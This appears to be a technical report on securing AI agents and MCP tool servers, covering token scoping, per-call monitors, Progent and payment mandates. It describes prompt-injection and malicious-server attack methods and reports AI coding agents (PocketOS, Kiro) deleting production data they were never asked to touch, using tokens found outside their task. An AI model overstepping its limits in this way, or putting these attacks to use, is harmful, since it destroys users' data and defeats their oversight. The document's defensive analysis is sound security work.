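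On average, the attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which a model received a tampered result. Success mostly means that the agent's final answer repeated the server's false information. The average includes attacks in which the server returned nothing, which almost always succeeded because a model cannot report data it never receives.

Attempts to make the agent fetch secrets such as SSH keys succeeded much less often, between 5% and 11% of the time. When the server instead gathered data in small pieces over many calls, the success rate ranged from zero for GPT-5 to 54.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that the main danger is quiet sabotage of the user's work rather than a hijacked agent. That is fair for most of the models they tested, but the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 is too high to dismiss.

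They also believe that the honest phase makes a model less cautious. The experiment does not establish this, because they leave varying the length of that phase to future work. But the honest phase certainly gets a server past a review done before anyone uses it.

A malicious server can do harm by giving false answers. In one type of attack, the server returned real data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price, and this worked in 90.6% of cases. A user who acts on the wrong price may lose money even though every tool call was proper and every program stayed within its permissions.

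Rostamzadeh and colleagues' defense, SHIELD, compares each reply with the server's earlier ones, looking for missing fields, unusual numbers and changes in the number of records. An attacker who behaves well at first to pass a review therefore gives SHIELD a record of normal behavior to compare against. SHIELD lowered the attacks' average success rate from 69.5% to 42.7% and wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest replies. But the share-price type of attack still succeeded 74% of the time, since genuine data about another company looks normal. SHIELD checks what the server returns to the agent, so it would have had nothing to detect in the postmark-mcp case.

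### Pinning versions and approving changes again

Users can also try to keep a server from changing after they have decided to trust it. The two main ways of doing so complement each other:

| Defense | postmark-mcp | Deadbugz |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the server's version | Keeps a clean version in place | Fails, because the trap was in the code from the start |
| Ask again when a tool's description changes | Fails, because the description stayed the same | Reveals the change after the third call |

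Pinning means recording the exact version of a package so that updates do not install automatically. Pinning version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have kept a user safe, but a user who first installed the package on 18 September would have pinned a version with the backdoor. Someone therefore has to compare each new version with the old one before moving to it. This would have been easy here, because Snyk found only one notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. The comparison has to use the package itself, because the code of version 1.0.18 still reported its version to the host as 1.0.0.

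Users cannot pin a remote server's version, because its operator can replace the code at any time. Most of the Deadbugz pull requests installed a remote server.

The host can detect a changed description by computing a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and input format when the user approves it. If the fingerprint later differs, the host suspends the tool and asks the user to approve it again. Fogel and Rashidi both recommend this, but MCP does not require it. A server can notify the host that its tools have changed, but the notice only prompts the host to fetch the new list, and a dishonest server can choose not to send it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, says that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

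Rashidi tested eight ways to plant instructions through a server and reports that MCP did not require a new approval for any of them. Only one of the eight involved a change after approval, so the finding depends on that one, though the result was the same with three separate libraries for building servers. The tests did not include a language model, so they show that the planted text arrives but not whether a model would obey it.

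A second approval helps only if the user can see the full text being approved. One of Rashidi's eight techniques hid the instructions in Unicode characters that ordinary programs do not display, so the approval view showed only "Formats code neatly" while the model also received the hidden instructions. Rashidi proposes that hosts visibly mark such characters or reject them.

The fingerprint must also cover more than tools, because productivity-suite also delivered its instructions through MCP's prompts, which are ready-made texts that a server offers to the host. Fingerprinting doesn't work for ordinary tool results, because they are supposed to differ from one call to the next. A server can therefore keep its descriptions fixed and put its instructions in a result without ever triggering a new approval.

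## How much does giving a tool narrower access help?

A hijacked agent or a malicious server can use a token only for what the token allows. Security engineers therefore try to give each program only the rights its job requires, a rule known as least privilege. The rule limits how much the owner can lose when an attack succeeds, but it does not make an attack less likely to succeed.

Let A be the set of operations that an agent's tokens authorize, and let W(A) be the largest loss that any sequence of those operations could cause. Suppose the owner replaces the tokens with narrower ones that authorize only a smaller set, A′. Then

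W(A′) ≤ W(A) whenever A′ ⊆ A,

because anyone who could cause a loss with A′ could have caused the same loss with A. It makes no difference whether a stranger's text, the server's author or the model's own mistake steers the tool.

The bound holds only if A includes every token the agent can obtain, even one that nobody meant to give it. It covers only harm done with the owner's tokens, not what an attacker can do with their own.

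### Four tokens for one task

In the running example, the developer wants the agent to read issue 12 in the private billing repository. This requires permission to read issues in that one repository, but the classic token with the `repo` scope allows far more. The table shows what an attacker who steers the model could still do through GitHub's server with each of four tokens.

| Token | Worst case through the GitHub server |
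|---|---|
| Classic token, `repo` scope, no expiry date | Read every private repository the developer can reach, publish the text in a public one, and delete files or merge bad code in any of them |
| Fine-grained token for the billing repository, read and write | Read the billing code, and delete files or merge bad code there |
| Fine-grained token for the billing repository, read only | Read the billing code into the conversation |
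| The same read-only token, valid for one hour | The same for an hour, then nothing |

Narrowing access from the first row to the second prevents the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The user in that demonstration asked about issues in one public repository, and a token for that repository alone would have given the agent no private text to publish. However, write access to a single repository can still affect other systems. If a server automatically runs the repository's code, bad code merged there also gets that server's access.

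A read-only token prevents changes on GitHub, but the billing code still enters the conversation. If the agent also has an email tool, it can email the code out.

Read-only access does less against a malicious server. The server's code could read the billing repository with the developer's token, then upload the contents to the attacker's GitHub account with a second token hidden in the code. The container would allow both requests because both go to GitHub, much as Claude Cowork's proxy allowed an upload made with an attacker's key. The developer's token limits what the server can read, but it doesn't restrict uploads made with the attacker's token.

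Putting an expiry date on a token does little to stop an attacker who plants text in an issue, because the agent follows the text while the token is still valid. Expiry helps more when someone copies a token or forgets one on a disk.

### The PocketOS deletion

A forgotten token caused one of the best-documented agent accidents. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. No attacker took part. The founder, Jer Crane, told the story the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

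1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The cloud provider Railway hosted the company's data.
2. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.
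4. It sent Railway's API a single request with the token and the volume's ID, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model writes such an explanation after the fact, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them, and Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model.

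Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental businesses that were his customers had no record of them. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The loss was temporary. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the company's dashboard, but that Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane gave the same figure. They connected more than a day after the deletion, since Crane was still waiting for an answer after 30 hours. Tom's Hardware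 reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that the data had apparently been restored in full.

Both sides agree that the token had far more authority than its job required. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) calls it a "long-lived account-scoped token". It could do anything Crane could do through the API, in every project he had access to.

### Did a narrower token exist?

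Crane and Railway disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a token with narrower access. Crane writes that Railway did not let users restrict a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full access. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed" but that Railway's token creation page did not make the choice obvious.

Railway's documentation partly supports each of them. Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of API token, plus OAuth for applications that act on behalf of users. The table adds reports about each kind from users and an employee.

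| Kind of access | Where it reaches | Which operations it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach | Whatever the user may do |
| Workspace token | One workspace, which can hold many projects | No separate limit for each operation |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Creating and deleting volumes, but not renaming them |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects the user picks | Depends on the level the user approves: viewer, member or admin |

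A Railway project token covers only one environment, so Crane was wrong to say that tokens could not be restricted by environment. But Railway offered no API token that could change domains and do nothing else, so he was right that they could not be restricted by operation.

The difference matters because a project token probably would not have saved the database. A project token for staging could not have deleted a production volume. But companies usually attach custom domains to the live service, so a token for Crane's purpose would probably have covered production and could still have deleted the volume. The user 0xsikipon reports in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens can delete volumes within their environment.

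A project token may not have been able to do the job. In a reply to seanbnu's *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, another user wrote that project tokens cannot attach custom domains, though no Railway employee confirmed this in the thread. If it is true, Crane needed a broader token, and the right scope Abdelwahab referred to did not exist for this task.

A Railway employee, replying to brezzy1337's *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, explained that an OAuth token needs admin-level access to delete a service, while a personal API token bypasses that check. If the same rule applies to volumes, an OAuth token with member-level access could not have deleted the database.

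Other Railway customers had asked for something simpler, which was read-only access. On Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether the API offered it and learned that tokens inherit the user's own rights. The reply implied that customers could work around this by inviting a second user with a lesser role and using that user's token. Another customer later asked for a read-only token specifically for work with AI agents.

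### Would a sandbox have stopped the deletion?

A sandbox rule limiting the agent's file access to the project folder might have kept the token out of reach, but only if the file containing the token was outside that folder. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab specifies where the file was. The rule would also have had to cover reading, which some sandboxes, including Claude Code's, allow by default.

A rule on network destinations would probably not have helped. The agent was working on an environment that Railway hosted, so it likely needed Railway's API. Railway uses a single API address for every project and environment, so, as with GitHub, a proxy that checked only destinations could not have distinguished the deletion from other requests. Blocking the address would have prevented the deletion, but also any part of the task that needed Railway.

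The case shows how a sandbox and narrow tokens depend on each other. The set A in the bound contains the rights of every token the agent can read, so a token in one forgotten file can enlarge A from a few operations in staging to a whole account. A sandbox rule that stops the agent from reading such files keeps their tokens out of A, but the owner still has to narrow the tokens that remain.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

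Excessive permissions also contributed to a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, rather than to AI, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorization before every action unless the user changes that setting. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which lets customers track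 their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer inquired about it.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called this claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible because they concern different steps. If the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and according to Amazon, the role it was using had permission to do so. Amazon does not address whether Kiro made that choice. The evidence comes from anonymous employees and the company that sells the product, so it can't settle how much Kiro contributed. But Amazon's explanation supports least privilege, because a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion, whoever attempted it.

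At both companies, people did not know how much access they had handed over. Crane thought he had a token for domains, and the AWS engineer's role was broader than expected. Before narrowing access, an owner has to find out what the existing access covers.

### Tokens that name an action and expire

Some providers let users choose which operations a token allows. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* lists scopes that each combine a type of resource with an action, such as `account:read`, which only allows viewing account details. With these scopes, Crane could have created a token that allowed changes to domains but no access to storage. GitHub's fine-grained tokens are similar. Each is limited to the resources of a single user or organization, and according to GitHub, an organization's owners can require their approval before any such token can access the organization's resources.

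A program can also obtain a new token for each job. A GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub as an account of its own, can request a token that expires after one hour. The app can restrict each token to chosen repositories and permissions, but cannot give it a permission that the app itself lacks. Railway's OAuth tokens also last an hour. A one-hour token for changing a domain would almost certainly have expired before the PocketOS agent found it. But if the token had still been valid, its short lifetime would not have helped, because the deletion took nine seconds.

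A system can narrow access further by issuing rights only when an action needs them, which engineers call just-in-time access. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that this is difficult because an agent needs one credential to ask for another. The usual solution is to give the agent a starting identity that proves which program is running but authorizes no action. A separate service then checks the user, the policy and the proposed call before issuing a token for that call.

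Limiting access by time is a poor substitute for ending it when the task ends, though. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after its task is finished, or expire partway through and interrupt it. A call that was proper early in a task may also be improper later. If a system asks users to renew permission too often, they will tend to choose an option like "remember my approval", which restores broad, lasting access.

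Similarly, canceling a token early does not always stop it from working immediately. Deleting a Railway API token takes effect at once, according to Railway. But when a user withdraws an application's OAuth access, a token the application already holds can work for up to an hour, although the application can no longer renew it.

### Rights that can only shrink

Narrowing access gets harder when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the developer's main agent creates a helper, or sub-agent, to read issue 12. If the helper gets a copy of the main agent's token, it has all of the main agent's rights. Two techniques avoid giving the helper this much access.

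In token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020, the main agent presents its token to an authorization server and requests another one for the helper. The server can issue a token that has fewer rights and records that the helper acts for the main agent, which acts for the developer. GitHub, or a proxy in front of it, could then read this chain from the token. The standard does not guarantee that the new token will have fewer rights, so *Delegation Without Trust* gives it full credit for recording the chain but only partial credit for narrowing rights.

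Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder narrow a token's access without contacting a server. The holder adds conditions, called caveats, such as "only the billing repository" or "only before 3 p.m." Caveats can only remove rights.

The format relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code. The service that issues the token has a secret key K and computes the first code from K and the token's identifier. Each added caveat cᵢ produces a new code from the previous one:

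s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

The token consists of the identifier, the list of caveats and only the latest code. Anyone with that code can add another caveat and compute the next code. To remove the last caveat, the helper would need the code from before it was added, which the token no longer contains. The service has K, so it can recompute the chain and reject a token if someone has removed or altered a caveat.

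Biscuit, a later format, has the same property but uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the secret used to create it.

The protection depends on the main agent passing on only the narrowed copy. It still has the broader token, which an attacker who takes over the main agent can use. The service must also be able to interpret each caveat, as Surapani and colleagues note. It can easily check a caveat that limits a token to one repository, but not one that limits it to "whatever fixing this bug requires", because no service can compare a request with that phrase. GitHub accepts only its own kinds of token, so the developer in the example would need a proxy that checks the caveats and then attaches a GitHub token.

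### How a chain of agents loses track of authority

Most multi-agent systems use neither technique. Surapani and colleagues describe how the agents' authority then comes to differ from what the user approved. The main agent summarizes the task for a helper agent and may leave out a restriction. The helper calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not the user. The service at the end of the chain receives a valid credential but has no record of what the user allowed.

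In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance helper without mentioning that the task was only to read. The helper has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the program that called it but has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

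*Delegation Without Trust* found that three popular toolkits for building multi-agent systems, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not restrict authority by default when one agent hands work to another. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent and inspected the code of the other two. They also studied MCP's authorization rules, which tie each token to one server but do not narrow rights when one agent delegates to another or record the chain of delegation across agents.

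They then built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every tool call against it. In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper with the main agent's broad token could take all 8,100. With the broker's narrower token, it could take 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is fast enough for practical use.

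The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is weak evidence about real systems. The broker allows whatever a scenario delegates, so the average reflects how few actions the researchers chose to delegate. No language model took part, and the researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same ideas. The more useful finding is that, unlike a shared token's reach, a helper's reach under the broker does not grow with the size of the company's systems.

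The broker ties each token to the program that received it, so a thief cannot use a stolen token elsewhere unless they can also pose as that program. An attacker who hijacks the helper does not need to steal a token, because the helper can still take the actions delegated to it, and the attacker can choose when it takes them and with what content.

### What narrow tokens leave open

Scopes describe types of operation, so a scope such as `email.send` allows an agent to send email without specifying to whom or about what. Surapani and colleagues mention Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can attach the details of a particular transaction to a request for access, but somebody still has to supply those details. A user who types "summarize and send the report" has asked for an outcome without listing the permitted recipients or documents. If the model fills them in, an attacker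 who steers the model can influence the list.

Gaps in a provider's permissions can also lead careful users to choose broader tokens. 0xsikipon wanted to automate changes with a project token, which Railway recommends for that purpose. The token could delete a volume but not rename one, so any change that included a rename required a workspace or account token. People still use GitHub's classic tokens for a similar reason.

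Many useful tasks also require access that an agent could use to do damage. An agent can explain issue 12 with read access alone, but to fix the bug it needs write access to the billing repository, which also lets it replace a file's contents with nonsense. The owner can protect other repositories by limiting write access to this one, but that doesn't reduce the harm a bad change to it could do.

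The broadest option is often the easiest to choose. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's "path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the work required. DigitalOcean offers detailed scopes, but the same page has a "Full Access" option, and a token created with it automatically gains access to new parts of the API as the company adds them. An app that requests a GitHub token without listing permissions gets all the permissions the app has. An organization can also narrow its employees' access but overlook its tokens. According to Railway, when a company turns on access groups, which limit the projects each person can see, its existing workspace tokens keep the same access as before.

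Two narrow grants can also be more dangerous in combination: if A and B are the rights in two tokens, the worst case W(A ∪ B) can exceed W(A) + W(B). Suppose one token only allows reading the billing repository, and another only allows commenting in a public one. With both tokens, an attacker who steers the model can publish the billing code on GitHub, which neither token allows alone. This works even if separate servers hold the tokens.

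Surapani and colleagues list how to limit such combinations among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents. They also describe combinations in which no single source contains the secret. An assistant that can read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of the four reveals alone. Making each token read-only would not prevent this, because the assistant only needs to read.

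## Can a deterministic check on each call stop the harmful ones?

A program between an agent and its tools can examine every call before it runs and refuse any that breaks a rule. The check is deterministic if no language model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. Because the check reads the call's arguments, it can be more specific than an access token's scope, for example by allowing payments to only one account when the scope allows payments in general. The check stops a harmful call whenever a rule about the tool and its arguments distinguishes that call from the ones the task needs.

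### Seeing a tool and being allowed to use it

Developers can limit what a model requests by keeping some tools off its list. Per-call authorization is a separate control that determines whether each call may run with its given arguments.

Suppose an online shop's agent has a tool called `update_payout_account`, which sets the bank account that receives the shop's earnings. The shop sometimes needs this tool, so it belongs on the list of allowed tools. Whether a call is harmless depends on the account number. Agent software usually also checks a call's format, but an attacker's account number has the same format as the shop's.

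In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited three popular toolkits to see which of these controls they provide by default. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex help developers build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let developers choose an agent's tools, but none checks the argument values of each call against a policy unless the developer adds that check.

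LangChain's code looks up the tool that the model named and runs it with the model's arguments. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but their return values do not stop it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and returns a "not found" result to the model if it does not. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions, and a Stripe key can have a restricted scope. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer or redirect address the model supplies.

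The audit covers specific versions of public source code and excludes the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server. Mellafe Zuvic does not class the findings as vulnerabilities, because the toolkits leave this check to whoever builds the agent. A developer who doesn't know that may assume a short tool list is enough.

### Three requirements from 1972

Security engineers call a component that checks every access against a policy a reference monitor. J. P. Anderson set three requirements for one in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, and Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply them to agents:

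- **Always invoked.** Every access has to go through the monitor. An agent with a command line and a GitHub token can contact GitHub directly, and a check on tool calls would never see the request.
- **Tamperproof.** The agent must not be able to change the monitor or its policy. If the policy is in a file that the agent can edit, injected text can have the agent edit it.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to examine the monitor thoroughly. That is feasible for a few dozen lines of code, but not for a language model.

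A sandbox helps with the first two. It can block every route to the network except the one that passes through the monitor, and it can keep the policy file out of the agent's reach. Even then, a monitor in front of a tool server checks only the call, so it would have missed the blind copy that postmark-mcp added after receiving the call.

### A payout to an unlisted account

Mellafe Zuvic also built a monitor, called ScopeGate. In its main demonstration, a hijacked model requests `update_payout_account` with the attacker's account number. The operator's policy lists one verified account, which belongs to the merchant. ScopeGate applies these stages in order:

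1. **Scope.** Is the tool in the policy? It is, so the call goes on to the next stage.
2. **Authorization.** Does each restricted argument have a permitted value? The attacker's account is not on the list, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, is the amount a finite number between zero and the ceiling?
4. **Idempotency.** Has the application supplied an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request? Tools that could pay twice need one.
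5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it has passed every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

LangChain's default code ran the identical call and changed the account in a simulated payment system.

Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 fixed ways of getting an unauthorized call past ScopeGate, such as look-alike letters and invisible characters, and none worked. In another test, the language model GLM-5.2 attacked for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate let through all ten legitimate calls.

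The fixed attacks did expose a bug in an earlier version. Programs use a value called NaN ("not a number") for the result of an undefined calculation, and any greater-than comparison with NaN is false. The earlier check refused an amount a when a > ceiling, so it let NaN through. The corrected check requires that a is finite and that 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling, which NaN fails. Even a check this short can have a hidden flaw, which is why Anderson's third requirement matters.

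Every attack in these tests broke one of ScopeGate's rules, so the zeros show that the code enforces its rules. They don't measure how much harm an attacker could do without breaking one. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show that ScopeGate rarely refuses one. A check that wrongly refused one in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

ScopeGate's protection depends on the policy coming from outside the model. Injected text can change the account number in the call, but it can't change the operator's list of verified accounts. If the model wrote that list, the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the list too. Mellafe Zuvic allows no entry to derive from a model's output at any stage, including when someone first sets up the policy. A person therefore has to maintain the list. For example, a merchant who opens a new bank account must add it before the agent can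 use it.

### Letting a model write the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid that work by having a language model write the policy, which ordinary code still enforces. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can continue with the task.

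In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. The policy model reads the user's request and allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack. The policy model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. These widen the policy, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient, and Progent applies the change automatically.
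4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent tries to comply, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

Progent distinguishes widening from narrowing with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Let Allowed(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ without approval only if

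Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P).

An attacker who fools the policy model can't silently gain new permissions, because someone has to approve them. This guarantee covers only calls that reach Progent. When Progent runs as a proxy outside the agent, calls to the agent's built-in tools can bypass it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office work. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. In each security case, a tool returns data containing planted instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many user tasks as it did without Progent.

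The test approved every request to widen a policy, to simulate a careless user. The guarantee therefore gave no protection, and the result depended on the policy model rarely proposing what the attacker wanted. Most of the protection came from the first policy, written before the model had read any untrusted text, which reduced attack success to 2.5% on its own. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval.

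### How Progent did in later tests

AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that filters looked strong in similar tests until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each filter. Narisetty's group therefore tested Progent with an attack designed for it. The attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorized, to try to get the policy model to add a rule allowing it.

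With Progent, the standard attack's success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded in only 2.6% of cases. The disguise may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and policy writer, with eight user tasks in each of three areas. In one area, no attack succeeded even without Progent. With Progent, the agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed far fewer tasks.

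*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger attacker, a language model that rewrites the planted text over six rounds, learning only how often each version succeeded. Against an agent running GPT-4o mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense and 7.7% with Progent. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack on the same model, let through 28.0%.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) report the least favorable results in *RATION*, where they tested Progent as a rival to their own system. They added two newer benchmarks. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks that force the agent to plan as it goes, and DTap covers 14 fields of work with attacks that an automated attacker wrote.

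| Test of Progent | Agent's model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% | Fell from 45.2% to 27.1% under attack |
| Ma and colleagues, AgentDojo with adaptive attacks | GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | Fell by at most 7 points without attacks |
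| Du and colleagues, AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 7.1% | Rose from 58.2% to 64.3% under attack |
| Du and colleagues, AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 2.2% | Fell from 55.1% to 4.1% under attack |
| Du and colleagues, DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% | 31.1% | Fell from 65.7% to 63.4% under attack |

A deterministic check reliably enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one. Progent helps in every test on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn it stops the attacks mostly by keeping the agent from working, and on DTap the policies don't block most of the attacks. The rows are not a ranking, because the models and attacks differ.

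### When the policy model reads the wrong text

Even a policy model that nobody has fooled can write a harmful policy if it gets the wrong input. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read, the host replaces the older part with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the host inserted the summary as a message from the user, and Progent looks for the user's request in those messages.

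In one experiment, a user gave an agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which stated the attacker's account number as plain data and contained no instruction. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when the policy model wrote it from the summary, but never when the model read the user's own messages instead.

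Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write a new policy for each request. The published version writes one policy at the start of a session, so a later summary can't replace the request the policy is based on. But a fixed policy also blocks later work. In sessions with two tasks and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

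They also prove that better summaries can't fully solve the problem. Let p_L be the probability that the policy allows the account in a record when a legitimate source wrote that record, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. For any system that sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part,

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between everything the system reads in the two cases. It is 0 if legitimate and forged records look the same and 1 if they never do. If the attacker's notice is indistinguishable from a real one, the system has to accept both equally often. Likewise, a sandbox that receives two identical requests, one legitimate and one harmful, has to allow both equally often.

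Their remedy attaches a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives and gives the policy model only the messages with valid codes, while the agent still reads the summary. In 40 attacked sessions with this remedy, no attacker's action went through. It can't protect a user who says "pay the account in the notice", because that instruction lets whoever wrote the notice choose the payee.

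### Caps, payees and signed mandates

Payments suit this kind of check better than most actions because the payee and the amount are separate arguments. An operator can list the approved payees and cap both each payment and the total.

The cap on the total matters because a limit on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. If each payment can be at most c, a hijacked agent that makes n payments can spend up to nc. A cap B on the total limits the loss to the smaller of nc and B. For example, a limit of $200 per payment allows $10,000 in 50 payments, but adding a $500 cap on the total limits the loss to $500. ScopeGate's stages check each amount separately, so an operator would have to add a running total.

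Other harmless-looking actions can also add up to harm. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that gets an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. Their system, RATION, takes limits from the user's request and enforces them on single calls and on totals. On AgentDyn, limits on single calls reduced attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%.

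Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) assigns the check to the companies that handle the payment. It uses mandates, signed records of what the user has authorized. If the user is present, they approve the finished shopping cart. If not, they approve constraints in advance in an "open" mandate, which can include a budget and the permitted means of payment. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a specific cart. The merchant and the company that issues the payment credential each check the closed mandate against the user's constraints.

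The closed mandates for the purchase and the payment contain the same fingerprint of the cart that the merchant signed, so nobody can use the approval for one cart to pay for another. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) deals with attacks that reuse a mandate or apply it in the wrong context, and AP2 version 0.2 (April 2026) added defenses against reuse. The agent still makes some choices, such as which of several open mandates to use, and AP2's *Flow Examples* don't specify how it should make that one.

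A valid signature can't show that the purchase is what the user wanted. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the earlier version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. Instructions hidden in one product's description got that product ranked first in 10 of 10 trials, and in 6 of those trials the product clearly contradicted the request. In another attack, a malicious user got the agent to reveal a different customer's data in 2 of 10 trials, and all the mandates remained valid in both attacks.

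The ranking attack's 10 out of 10 result is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts rankings, not purchases. In the version tested, the user still had to approve the cart and could have noticed the wrong shoes. When the user is absent, only the constraints in the open mandate protect them. A $150 budget limits the loss to $150 but still lets the agent spend up to that amount on the attacker's shoes.

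Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate*. They list 48 threats and rate eight as high-risk in at least one setup. They demonstrated all eight on their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. The signatures protect a transaction once someone has signed it, but not the product listings, tool results and messages that shaped it.

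### Harm that breaks no rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice for $120. The plumber is an approved payee and the payment limit is $200. If injected text changes the amount to $190, the payment passes both checks. A stricter rule would need the correct amount, but if that amount appears only in the invoice, the rule has to rely on a document that the attacker may have altered.

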